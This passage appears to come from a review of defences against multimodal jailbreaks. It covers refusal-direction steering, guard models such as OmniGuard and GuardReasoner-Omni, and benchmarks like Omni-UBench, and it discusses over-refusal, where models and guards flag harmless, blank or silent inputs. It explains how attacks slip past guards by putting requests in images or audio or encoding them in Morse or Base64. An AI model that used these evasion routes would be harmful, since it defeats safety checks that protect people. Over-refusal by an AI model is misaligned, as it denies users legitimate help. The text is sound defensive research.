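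AEGIS also made the models refuse more harmless questions that contain alarming words. The increase averaged 6.3 percentage points, but Gemma 4's rate rose from 10.8% to 21.2%. The gate prevents a larger increase. Qwen2-Audio's refusals of these questions rose by 5.3 points with the gate, and by 21.9 points when Liao and colleagues left the additions on for every input.

Whether the gate detects harm is less certain. The harmless training recordings were synthetic readings of ordinary requests, while many attacks had altered sound or several speakers, so a gate could separate the two partly by how they sounded. AEGIS stopped nearly all multi-speaker attacks even when its training included none, but this would also happen if the gate treated any unfamiliar recording as dangerous. The test for false alarms also used clean synthetic speech, so it could not reveal this. Harmless conversations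 between several people would be a better test. The probes that revealed the gap may have the same weakness.

AEGIS also learns from harmful recordings, so it doesn't show that a refusal signal from text is enough for audio. SARSteer, a method that steers audio models towards refusal without training them, did less well on Qwen2-Audio. With SARSteer, 26.9% of the multi-speaker attacks still succeeded, and refusals of harmless questions rose by 41.6 points.

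### When only the combination is dangerous

A similar gap appears when harmless text becomes dangerous beside an image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Xiao, Cui and colleagues, reports that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text stated the danger, but only 53.3% of the time when the danger was in the image. The researchers read 200 of the model's failures. In 37% of them, the answer ignored the dangerous part of the image, and in the other 63%, it responded to that part without recognising the safety risk. In one case, the model correctly identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts.

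The study also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of an input. In the layers involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to the text, while the harmful parts of images received 3.0% of the attention to the image. These shares aren't directly comparable, because an image usually has many more tokens than a short question, so a single object may get a small share even if the model detects it.

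Xiao and colleagues propose a method called safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT). It starts from a different direction: the average for harmful typed requests that the model refused, minus the average for dangerous image-text pairs that it failed to refuse. SRT picks the layer with the largest

G = Δ<sub>dangerous</sub> − Δ<sub>harmless</sub>

where each Δ is the rise in the model's tendency to refuse when the direction is added. A direction that pushes everything towards refusal has a low G. In Qwen3-VL-8B the most selective layers came just before those where refusal takes shape. SRT then trains the direction, but not the model, to keep its effect on dangerous pairs and disturb harmless ones as little as possible.

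The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B gave unsafe answers. SIUO is the benchmark from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*.

| Test | Without SRT | With SRT |
|---|---|---|
| SIUO: safe text and safe image | 46.7% | 19.8% |
| HoliSafe: safe text and safe image | 56.7% | 19.4% |
| VLSBench: safe text and unsafe image | 34.1% | 1.5% |
| HoliSafe: safe text and unsafe image | 92.5% | 64.5% |

The SIUO result is the most encouraging because the share of answers that were both safe and helpful also rose, from 38.2% to 69.9%. SRT can't have achieved that by making the model refuse everything. The very low figure for VLSBench is less informative because VLSBench also supplied the 300 dangerous pairs for training. On the same type of input from HoliSafe, almost two-thirds of answers were still unsafe.

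### Is the refusal mechanism broken or bypassed?

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 972 typed requests with versions that moved part of the content into an image. Qwen2.5-VL refused 82% of the unsafe typed requests but only 50% of the multimodal versions. Refusal rates also fell from 83% to 57% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 69% to 47% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The models might have refused less often because the multimodal versions expressed the harmful request less clearly. To rule this out, the researchers used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash to check whether the two versions in each pair had the same intent. These two models labelled 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs as matching. But they received only the text of the multimodal version, which was often just a neutral request about something in the image, so they could not check whether the image conveyed the harm. Their instructions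 also stated that the multimodal version was meant to match the typed request.

In a second, more convincing check, GPT-5.4-mini judged whether four open models' answers to the multimodal versions addressed the original typed requests. On average, 92% did so at least partly, so the models had usually understood the requests.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the refusal direction from text still works when an image is present. When they shifted the activations for 50 harmless image-text inputs along this direction, the four models refused 68% to 92% of the inputs. The models refused 0% to 8% after an equal shift in the opposite direction, and 0% to 18% after an equal shift in an unrelated direction. The models therefore still have the refusal mechanism, but unsafe images often fail to trigger it.

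To measure how often this happened, Zhang and colleagues found how far harmless inputs had to move along the refusal direction before a model refused them. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of unsafe typed requests lay beyond that point, but only 43% of the multimodal versions did. They measured from the average of harmless multimodal inputs, which removes the lean towards refusal that D'Incà and colleagues found in images, much as the coloured images do in MARS. The two results therefore need not conflict, and both studies found that unsafe images lie too close to safe ones along the refusal direction.

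MMAligner retrains the model to move unsafe inputs across the boundary. For an input with activations e, the distance past the boundary is

δ = (e − μ<sub>harmless</sub>) · d̂ − τ

where μ<sub>harmless</sub> is the average for harmless multimodal inputs and τ is the boundary's distance from it. For unsafe inputs, training minimises a weighted sum of log(1 + e<sup>−δ</sup>), where e is now the mathematical constant, and max(0, δ)². The first term penalises inputs that fall short of the boundary, and the second penalises those that go too far past it. Further terms keep the activations for harmless inputs where they were.

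After training on 200 pairs, the four models refused 97% to 100% of unsafe inputs in two other benchmarks, and their scores on an ordinary test fell by about 1% on average. On SaLAD, a benchmark of everyday situations, the average refusal rate rose from 24% to 75%. These rates include some answers that only described the image, which the judge also counted as refusals.

### SafeSteer: choosing safer words

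*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the model is generating its response. At each of the first few steps, it takes the most likely next tokens and scores the activations each would produce, using a probe trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. When the request is harmful, refusals score higher than harmful answers, so the system favours high-scoring tokens. This can work only if the model already gives a refusal a fairly high probability.

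SafeSteer also adds a vector to the activations when the probe classifies a request as harmful. The vector is meant to make the backbone's activations for harmful images more like those for harmful text. However, the printed formula subtracts the average for text attacks from the average for image attacks, which would push activations the wrong way. The formula may be a misprint, or the vector may help for some other reason. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the vector raised the attack success rate from 36.6% to 47.9% for written words, but only from 36.2% to 36.6% for generated pictures.

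On FigStep's images of written requests, SafeSteer cut the attack success rate from 35.2% to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 42.8% to 23.4% for LLaVA. It also lowered scores on the ordinary questions in MM-Vet, from 57.5 to 52.2 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 31.0 to 27.6 for LLaVA. The drop may be larger on other ordinary questions, because the harmless examples for the probe also came from MM-Vet.

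The five methods differ in how much they rely on text:

| Method | Harmful non-text data used | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| MARS | None | Activations for the first token |
| SafeSteer | 150 images | Choice of early tokens, and activations for flagged requests |
| MMAligner | 200 image-text pairs | The model's weights |
| SRT | 300 image-text pairs | Activations at one layer |
| AEGIS | Two or three collections of recordings | Later layers, for flagged recordings |

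Only MARS tests whether a direction learned entirely from text is enough.

### One refusal direction, many signs of danger

The success of MARS need not conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that visual safety does not depend on a few neurons and may be spread over many directions, because the two studies tested different things. Adding a refusal direction shows that it can trigger refusal, but not how many directions normally contribute to refusal. Removing directions to see which refusals disappear tests which directions those refusals depend on.

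Research on text models supports this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack had suppressed its refusal. This may have happened in the audio models in the AEGIS study.

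However, MARS uses the text direction to decide which images to steer, as well as to trigger refusal. If the features that mark images as unsafe are spread over many directions, a single direction should detect some unsafe images and miss others. This fits the results, since the steered models refused 43% to 79% of unsafe images. But MARS may have pushed some of the remaining images towards refusal, just not far enough.

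Other evidence suggests that any one direction may be of limited use. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites studies in which steering generalised unreliably, and others in which directions found by probes had no effect on what the model did.

### Do probes detect harm or wording?

Image detectors can score well by responding to style instead of danger, and probes for typed requests can score well by responding to wording instead of harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on text models in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes were at least 98% accurate on requests from the datasets they were trained on. But probes trained on one set of harmful requests recognised only 12% to 43% of the harmful requests in another, depending on the model.

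The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure. For instance, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original data.

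This study included Alpaca and MaliciousInstruct, the pair of datasets that D'Incà and colleagues used to compute their refusal direction. Probes trained on this pair labelled only 11% to 22% of the rewritten requests correctly. The refusal direction in MARS may therefore partly reflect the difference between two styles of typed instruction.

But wording can't explain all of MARS's results. In the captioning test, the safe and unsafe images came with the same kind of request, so the difference in refusals must have come from the images. The models could still have reacted to superficial features, such as blood or weapons, regardless of the situation shown. A stricter test would compare images that share such features but should get different verdicts, like the rooftop and hang-glider photos.

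The objection applies more directly to AEGIS and SafeSteer, which train probes to detect danger. Even the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which pushing along the direction caused refusals, show only that the direction controls refusal, not that the right inputs end up on the refusing side.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether requests were harmful. Three models correctly classified at least 96.5% of harmful requests and 99.8% of harmless ones. So the models could recognise harm in plain text, even though the probes had learned an easier distinction.

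### Weak text safety and access to the model

Reusing a refusal signal from text requires a model that refuses harmful text. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions that D'Incà and colleagues used, so they had to compute its refusal direction from those 33. MARS still raised the model's refusal rate by 32 percentage points on HADES and by 28 on requests to caption unsafe images, but both rates started near zero, so the model did not refuse most harmful inputs.

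Training that includes harmful images can raise a model's refusal rate on multimodal requests above its rate on text. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 42% of unsafe typed requests in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but after training with MMAligner it refused all the unsafe multimodal requests in their test. Gaps in what the model treats as harmful are harder to fix. If a model answers dangerous typed questions in some specialised field, its refusal direction includes no examples from that field, and a check that reuses the direction may miss the same kinds of questions in images and speech.

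These methods also need access to the model's activations or weights. The company that runs a closed model has this access, but its customers and most outside researchers don't. Zhang and colleagues could measure how far refusals fell in GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but they could test their defence only on open models.

Anyone who runs an open model can switch off a defence that adds a vector while the model runs. MMAligner changes the weights instead, so its protection is harder to lose by accident. After further training on 1,000 ordinary examples, models with MMAligner still refused 83% of unsafe inputs on average, compared with 44% for models that had received conventional safety training. Someone can still deliberately remove the protection by retraining the model for that purpose or removing the refusal direction itself.

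## Do guard models judge meaning or surface cues?

A guard model runs separately from the model it protects, so a company can put one in front of a closed model whose activations it can't access. Early guards mostly handled text. Several now accept images, audio and video too, and some write out reasons for their verdicts.

A guard can score well on standard tests without judging meaning. If the attacks in its training data share certain phrases or image styles, it can learn to flag those cues, much as the probes in *False Sense of Security* learned to detect wording. It would then miss harmful requests that lack the cues and block harmless ones that contain them. Some developers hope to prevent this by training guards to explain their decisions.

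### OmniGuard: verdicts with written reasons

Zhu, Wen and colleagues released the guard model OmniGuard in December 2025. They combined existing safety datasets into more than 210,000 samples of text, images, video, audio and image-text pairs. Each sample has a label and, if it is unsafe, the policy categories it violates. Other models wrote a critique explaining each label: gpt-oss-120b for text, Qwen3-VL-235B for images and video, and Kimi-Audio-7B for audio.

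These models received the correct label and categories along with the sample, so their critiques are unlikely to contradict the labels. But this also means that each critique justifies an answer the model was given. Given the label "unsafe", a model may produce a plausible reason even if it can't detect the danger in the photo.

The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to produce a verdict, the violated categories and a critique. Training minimises

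L = L<sub>verdict</sub> + L<sub>categories</sub> + L<sub>critique</sub>

where each term measures the error in one part of the output. For the rooftop photo with "I want to fly", a correct output would be the verdict "unsafe", a category such as self-harm, and an explanation that the person may be about to jump.

The paper describes this as "slow thinking", but its output format puts the verdict before the critique. A language model writes one token at a time, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't change it. If OmniGuard follows this format, the critiques can improve its verdicts only through training. A service that needed only the verdict could also stop the output after the verdict and avoid most of the delay.

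### What do the critiques add?

To measure the effect of the critiques, Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained another version of the 7-billion-parameter model on the labels alone. The table gives average F1 scores. For video and audio, the scores before training are averages of the paper's results on two test sets.

| Input | Before training | Labels only | Labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
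| Images | 56.3 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Video | 66.5 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 63.7 | 65.8 |

Labels account for most of the improvement, between 9 and 18 points, and critiques add another 1 to 2. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so chance could explain part of the gains from critiques, but all four go in the same direction.

Critiques made more difference when text came with another modality. The guard trained on labels alone was less accurate than the untrained model on text with video and text with audio. The guard trained with critiques improved on both, and on text with images. Zhu, Wen and colleagues conclude that critiques help the guard learn principles instead of surface patterns.

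However, these three test sets contain only harmful inputs, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. A guard that had become more likely to flag any input, harmful or not, would also score higher. Ruling this out would require testing the guards on harmless combinations of the same kinds.

### GuardReasoner-Omni: reasoning before the verdict

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that writes its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning can affect it. The guard also starts from Qwen2.5-Omni and accepts all four modalities. Larger models, again given the correct labels, wrote reasoning for 181,000 training samples, and a language-model judge checked and revised it.

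After training on these examples, the guard goes through reinforcement learning on samples that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. It judges both the user's request and the protected model's answer, and earns 0.5 for each correct verdict. If both are correct, it loses

β × tanh(max(0, L − L<sub>target</sub>) / L<sub>target</sub>)

where L is the length of its output, L<sub>target</sub> is a target length and β sets the largest possible penalty. Suppose the target is 100 tokens and β is 0.5. An output of 200 tokens with two correct verdicts earns 1 − 0.5 × tanh(1), or about 0.62. With only one correct verdict it earns 0.5 at any length, so the guard has no reason to cut its reasoning short on cases it finds hard. This reward cut the average output from about 280 tokens to 177, and accuracy rose slightly.

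The 7-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 86.4 for detecting harmful requests, with 92.4 on images. Four of the five image test sets had also supplied training data, so the image score mostly measures performance on material similar to what the model was trained on.

### MultiGuard: a classifier on shared representations

MultiGuard is much smaller and gives no reasons. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), who first called it OmniGuard as well, trained a small neural network on the activations of the model it protects. They chose the layer where an image and its caption, or a recording and its transcript, have the most similar activations. Their measure is

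U = (average similarity of matching pairs) − (average similarity of mismatched pairs)

where similarity is the cosine similarity of the activations. If matching pairs average 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.3, U is 0.5. A classifier trained on a layer with a high U should, in principle, treat the same content alike in either modality.

Because the protected model computes these activations anyway, MultiGuard adds almost no delay. On a set of typed harmful requests, it was about 120 times faster than the next fastest guard. It correctly classified 95.4% of image-and-text attacks, but five of the six test sets behind this figure contain only harmful inputs, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100% on those five. The classifier's training data for images had 3,024 harmful pairs and only 517 harmless ones.

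### Omni-UBench: taking the harm away

A better test would remove the harm from an input and see whether the guard still flags it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, did this. Their benchmark combines 37 datasets into about 183,000 samples, and they used it to compare seven general models and eight guards. It gives each system three scores out of 100:

- *Safety* measures how well it detects harmful requests, including attacks.
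- *Utility* is the share of ordinary harmless questions that it passes.
- *Reliability* is 100 minus the percentage of inputs that it wrongly flags in two special tests.

One of these tests, the masking test, replaces the content of inputs from seven safety datasets with a placeholder of the same length: repeated filler words, a white image, silence or a blank video. Nothing harmful is left, so every flag is a mistake.

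The wording test pairs harmless images, recordings and videos with instructions typical of multimodal attacks, such as a request for steps to perform an activity shown in an image. Such a request is harmless if the activity is. The researchers paired instructions and media at random, so a few combinations may be odd or even unsafe, but probably too few to affect the results much.

Five of the systems start from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which makes them easier to compare. Wang, Chen and colleagues built their own version of MultiGuard on this model, so its results may not match those of the original. They also trained a guard on about 9,400 samples with labels but no reasons.

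| System | Attack detection score | Masked inputs flagged | Harmless content with attack wording flagged | Ordinary questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard training | 70.0 | 21% | 34% | 95% |
| Labels only | 95.4 | 19% | 69% | 97% |
| MultiGuard | 95.2 | 77% | 70% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 80.3 | 0.4% | 50% | 74% |
| OmniGuard | 60.6 | 0.4% | 4% | 97% |

MultiGuard's high score for detecting attacks is less impressive given that it also flagged 77% of empty inputs. It passed 96% of ordinary questions, so it may have learned to recognise those and treat anything unfamiliar as dangerous.

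The two reasoning guards flagged almost no masked inputs. They differed most clearly from the other models on blank images, where both reasoning guards flagged none, the model without guard training flagged 68%, and the guard trained on labels flagged 77%. This suggests that the reasoning guards' verdicts depend on something in the input.

The comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the reasoning guards had about 20 times as much training data as the guard trained on labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5, two general models not specially trained as guards, didn't flag masked inputs either. A fairer comparison would run the masking test on the labels-only version of OmniGuard.

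### The same pictures with different questions

GuardReasoner-Omni did much worse on the wording test. The harmless images in this test come from MME, a set of ordinary questions about pictures. The guard flagged 21% of these inputs with their original questions and 74% with wording typical of attacks. MultiGuard flagged almost none with the original questions and 84% with the attack wording. OmniGuard flagged 3% in both cases.

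Some of the attack wording comes from MM-SafetyBench, whose images contain real harmful content. Comparing the two sets roughly shows how much the content matters when the wording is similar. GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 93% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks and 74% of the harmless images, a gap of only 19 points. The gap was 32 points for OmniGuard (35% and 3%) and 48 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash (85% and 37%).

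GuardReasoner-Omni still relied on wording, even though it writes its reasoning before its verdict. OmniGuard, which gives its reasons last, relied on wording far less. But OmniGuard missed nearly two-thirds of the MM-SafetyBench attacks, so some of its good results may come from flagging few inputs of any kind. Its weakest results include those on encoded inputs and on inputs that are harmful in combination.

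A guard model can reasonably treat a phrase as evidence of an attack if nearly everyone who uses it is attacking the system. The phrase stops being useful evidence once attackers change their wording, and until then the guard model also blocks honest users who happen to use it.

Text guards have similar weaknesses. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) moved the harmful part of a prompt to different positions and added harmless filler. Several guards became much less accurate when the harmful part came early in a long prompt, although moving it should not affect the verdict. The paper also found that the guards' unsafe scores often jumped as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a single fragment can sometimes be enough to show that a prompt is harmful.

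### Training for attacks can make a guard less reliable

Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned five general models as guards and emphasise two of them. Qwen3-Omni-30B's attack detection score rose by 21.2 points and its reliability score fell by 12.4. MiniCPM-o-4.5 gained 47.5 points in detection and lost 30.7 in reliability. Each reliability score below is an average across the masking and wording tests.

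| Model | Attack detection score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 67.7 → 88.9 | 88.6 → 76.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 33.3 → 80.8 | 95.4 → 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 70.0 → 95.4 | 72.4 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 76.8 → 93.7 | 12.3 → 61.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 29.8 → 89.5 | 51.1 → 64.6 |

The last two models improved on both measures, so better detection doesn't always reduce reliability. Both had started with poor reliability, which left plenty of room to improve. The three that started with better reliability all became less reliable.

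MiniCPM-o-4.5 flagged no silent recordings before fine-tuning, but flagged 96% of them afterwards. Its utility score fell slightly, from 99.3 to 98.5, so a developer who tested only ordinary questions would not have noticed this side effect.

The gains in detection may also be smaller on new attacks, because the training data included different samples from several of the test datasets. If harmful training examples often contain a certain phrase and harmless ones rarely do, the guard can reduce its training error by learning to flag the phrase. Adding harmless examples with the same phrase would remove that shortcut, much as the contrasting images in *ContraSafe-VL* do.

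### How blocking almost everything can look safe

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, before any training as a guard, has a safety score of 80.3, compared with 67.1 for OmniGuard-7B. But the Qwen model let through only 7% of ordinary questions about images and flagged every masked text, so someone who looked at safety alone would choose the wrong system.

Omni-UBench's balanced score takes this into account by multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, safety is 80.3, utility is 34.5 and reliability is 12.2:

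(80.3 × 34.5 × 12.2)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 32.3

A simple average would give 42.3. Multiplying penalises a very low score more heavily. A guard that blocked every input would have zero utility and zero reliability, so its balanced score would be zero. OmniGuard-7B gets 86.0.

One weakness of the balanced score is that high utility and reliability can make up for missed attacks. MiMo-V2.5 leads with 91.9, ahead of every dedicated guard. But for a service that handles dangerous biological questions, a guard with higher recall might be the better choice, even if it raises more false alarms.

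### Are the written reasons true?

A guard model can reach a correct verdict but give a false explanation for it. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for two faults in the explanations from guards for images and text. A guard may describe something that isn't in the image, such as a knife. Or it may describe the image correctly but misjudge what it means for safety, for example by treating a chef's knife in a kitchen as a threat.

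They found both faults across several models, datasets and ways of generating explanations. Larger or more accurate guards did not consistently make fewer of these errors. Wang, Zhao and colleagues reduced the errors with a training method that rewards a guard for using tools only when they make its explanation fit the image better.

An explanation that mentions a nonexistent knife could persuade staff reviewing a flagged request to uphold a wrong verdict. Even a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the guard reached its verdict for that reason, which limits what developers can learn from reading explanations. The masking and wording tests give better evidence because they change the input and measure whether the verdict changes.

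### Did the guard refuse, or did the model?

When a guard is placed in front of a model, either can stop a harmful request. Most studies report only the combined result, but Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the guard's blocks and the model's refusals separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their guards replaced the model's answer with a fixed message when they blocked a request, so the researchers could count blocks exactly. A language-model judge then counted the model's refusals among the remaining answers.

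They tested WildGuard, a text guard, in front of two open models. The table gives the results per 100 harmful requests.

| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral instruction, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| An encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

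For example, 28 blocks and 34 refusals give the guard a share of 28/62, or 45%. The 99% comes from a test whose conditions can't occur in practice, because no attacker would give the guard the original request as well as the encoded one. A researcher can do this by accident if the test data stores both versions and the software passes the wrong one to the guard. In this experiment, giving the guard the original request lowered the attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%. Zhang and colleagues found that MM-SafetyBench stores both versions, but found no other published result inflated by this mistake.

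The mistake does affect their own work on ECSO, the method that captions an image and answers again. In one test, attaching an unrelated image appeared to make ECSO cut the attack success rate by 63 points. When ECSO's internal prompts contained only the encoded request, the reduction was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the original reduction came from letting the model answer the original request, which it recognised and refused. The group's similar results for blank and unrelated images, described earlier, may therefore overstate how much ECSO helps against encoded requests.

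Zhang and colleagues also compared a text guard with GuardReasoner-VL, an image-and-text predecessor of GuardReasoner-Omni. They put 100 harmful requests into images as plain, readable text and sent them to InternVL3-8B. With the text guard, the system refused 91 requests, but the guard itself blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from InternVL3-8B. With GuardReasoner-VL, the system refused all 100, and the guard blocked 99 of them.

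Even a correct count of blocks can exaggerate a guard's value. InternVL3-8B refused 91 requests with no help from the text guard, so GuardReasoner-VL prevented at most about nine harmful answers. With Pixtral-12B, which often answers such requests, GuardReasoner-VL made a much larger difference, cutting the attack success rate from 60% to 2%. The rates with two text guards were 59% and 61%. A company that tested a text guard only with InternVL3-8B could switch to Pixtral-12B and lose nearly all its protection against written requests in images.

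The text guards never received the images, so they could not have misjudged them. They also blocked none of 200 harmless requests in images, so their verdict was the same whatever the image contained. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests when they were typed and 99 when they were in images. A check on meaning needs this invariance, but the result shows it only for plain text in an image, which is among the easiest changes of form to handle.

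### How much delay does reasoning add?

A guard that writes its reasoning before its verdict makes every user wait, most of whom have harmless requests. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a text guard that writes a case for "safe" and a case for "unsafe" before choosing. It took 0.66 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.07 seconds for a guard without reasoning. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which unrestricted reasoning added 171% to the delay and one-sentence reasoning added 35%.

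A guard can also keep its intermediate steps as vectors inside the model instead of writing them out as words, which researchers call latent reasoning. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a text guard in stages to do this. It matched the F1 score of GuardReasoner, the original version that reasons in text, and ran 12.9 times faster. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for guards with 8 billion parameters. Its latent-reasoning guard took 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.79 for GuardReasoner, and had a slightly higher F1 score for judging requests (82.8 compared with 81.0).

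These results suggest that a guard can keep the accuracy gained from training on reasoning without writing the reasoning out each time. They cover only typed text, and neither comparison tests whether the faster guards rely less on wording. For a voice assistant, where a pause of more than half a second is noticeable, a developer might use a fast guard on every request and a slower one only on requests that the first flags as uncertain. The fast guard would have to flag those requests reliably, which MultiGuard's verdicts on blank images suggest is hard.

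## Do these defences work on transformations they were not built for?

Researchers often report that a defence "generalises", but they mean quite different things by it. Suppose a guard model has learned from typed harmful requests and from photographs of such requests. An input could then be new to it in four ways:

- *New examples.* Someone types or photographs a harmful request that was not in the training data.
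- *A new modality.* Someone reads a request aloud to a guard that has had no safety training on speech.
- *A new encoding.* Someone disguises a request in a code or layout that the training data did not include.
- *An attacker who adapts.* Someone watches which inputs the guard blocks and keeps changing the request until one gets through.

Most of the tests described so far used new examples. The tests of AEGIS on recordings from a collection left out of its training are mainly of this kind, though some recordings also had unfamiliar alterations. D'Incà and colleagues applied MARS to video, which was a new modality for it because they had used no harmful videos to build it. The text normaliser that merged none of the 100 variants of each request failed on a new encoding. Sometimes an attack moves to a modality that the defence does not target. CIDER and ECSO, which target images, barely helped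 against text attacks in the comparison by Yeon and colleagues.

### Leaving one modality out of training

Zhu and colleagues trained four versions of their guard model OmniGuard, each time leaving out text, images, video or audio. They then compared F1 scores on each modality with and without training on it:

| Modality | Training included it | Training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
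| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Average given in the paper | 81.8 | 79.4 |

The averages match the rows only if audio is excluded. With audio, they would be 77.5 and 75.8. The text scores may also contain an error. In the paper's main results, OmniGuard-7B has an F1 of 77.2 and an accuracy of 88.0 on text, but the scores listed for this test are 88.1 and 80.1, as if someone had swapped the two columns. None of this changes the main finding that leaving out a modality lowers scores by only about two points.

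A small drop means little unless guard training improved scores in the first place. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model behind OmniGuard-7B, scored 56.3 on images before any guard training, while the version of OmniGuard trained on everything except images scored 76.8. If the two scores come from comparable models and the same test sets, training on other modalities added about 20 points on images. The same comparison gives about 10 points each for video and audio. This is good evidence that safety training can carry over to a modality it did not cover.

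Zhu and colleagues go further and conclude that OmniGuard has learned "modality-invariant" representations of unsafe content. Their test is too weak to establish this, because the modality left out of training was always similar to the training data. A video is a series of images, for example, so a guard trained on images has already learned much of what it needs for video.

The audio test is even less demanding. Half of it consists of typed prompts from a collection called WildGuardMix, which Zhu and colleagues converted to speech with a synthesiser. OmniGuard's training data includes almost 87,000 other typed prompts from the same collection, labelled by the same rules. Qwen2.5-Omni could also understand speech before Zhu and colleagues trained it as a guard. So the version without audio training only had to recognise a familiar kind of prompt in a clear synthetic voice, which would have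 been just as easy from an ordinary transcript. The test doesn't include speech whose tone changes its meaning, such as "I want to fly" said through tears.

The other half of the audio test, MuTox, uses recorded speech. On MuTox, even the full OmniGuard-7B had an F1 of 43.7, compared with 87.8 on the spoken copies. Zhu and colleagues give only the average of the two scores for the version without audio training, so its performance on recorded speech is unknown.

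Results on the spoken copies do show a link between typed and spoken requests. The version trained without text did worse on them, even though it had trained on speech. This also explains why the audio score is slightly higher for versions trained without audio. The score for versions trained on audio includes the version trained without text, which lowers it.

### New modalities and false alarms

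A guard can catch harmful requests in a new modality and still handle harmless ones badly. In *Omni-UBench*, a comparison of guards, Wang and colleagues describe GuardReasoner-Omni as a guard for text, images and video, although it also accepts audio.

The 7-billion-parameter version flagged 99% of harmful requests that arrived as audio alone. It also flagged 37% of ordinary spoken questions, compared with 1% of typed ones. OmniGuard-7B, which was trained on audio, flagged 95% of the harmful audio requests and 2% of the ordinary spoken questions.

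GuardReasoner-Omni's training did include videos, but it still flagged 47% of ordinary questions about them. The lack of audio training is therefore probably not the whole cause of its false alarms.

### Can a guard flag a code it can't read?

Two sets of attacks in *Omni-UBench* use encoded requests. CipherChat contains text requests in codes such as Morse, and MML contains images of requests that have also been disguised. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that each of several systems flagged. It also shows results for SIUO, in which a safe text and a safe image are harmful together, and for harmless images with wording typical of attacks.

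| System | Encoded text | Encoded text in images | Jointly harmful | Harmless images, attack wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 93 | 71 | 37 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99 | 95 | 58 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0 | 13 | 29 | 45 |
| Same model, trained on labels only | 75 | 100 | 32 | 88 |
| MultiGuard | 75 | 100 | 51 | 84 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 0 | 67 | 73 | 74 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

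OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni flagged none of the encoded text, and neither did Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model both are built on. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 flagged nearly all of it without guard training. Most likely, the two larger models can decode the requests and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B mostly can't. Training it to explain its verdicts on readable inputs would not teach it to decode Morse. Wei and colleagues described the same weakness in filters that can't decode Base64.

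The guard trained on labels flagged 75% of the encoded text, although its training examples included neither CipherChat nor MML. A smaller guard with 3 billion parameters flagged all of it after the same training. Both may have learned to flag any text that looks like a code, or the wording that comes with it, since they are unlikely to have learned to decode from examples that contained no codes. The high scores on encoded images are even less convincing, because MultiGuard and the guard trained on labels also flagged more than 80% of the harmless images with attack wording.

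Gemini and MiMo could be using the same shortcut, at least in part. Both encoded sets contain only harmful requests, so a system that flagged every coded message would score 100%. Both models let most ordinary questions through, so they don't flag everything, but none of those questions is in code. Harmless requests in code, such as a soup recipe in Morse, would be a better test. The codes may also not have been new to these two models, since researchers published CipherChat well before Google and Xiaomi released the models.

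Flagging all encoded text might be sensible for a homework service, where children rarely use encodings such as Morse code, but it would be a poor policy for a programming assistant, whose users often paste in Base64 for ordinary reasons.

### Jointly harmful inputs

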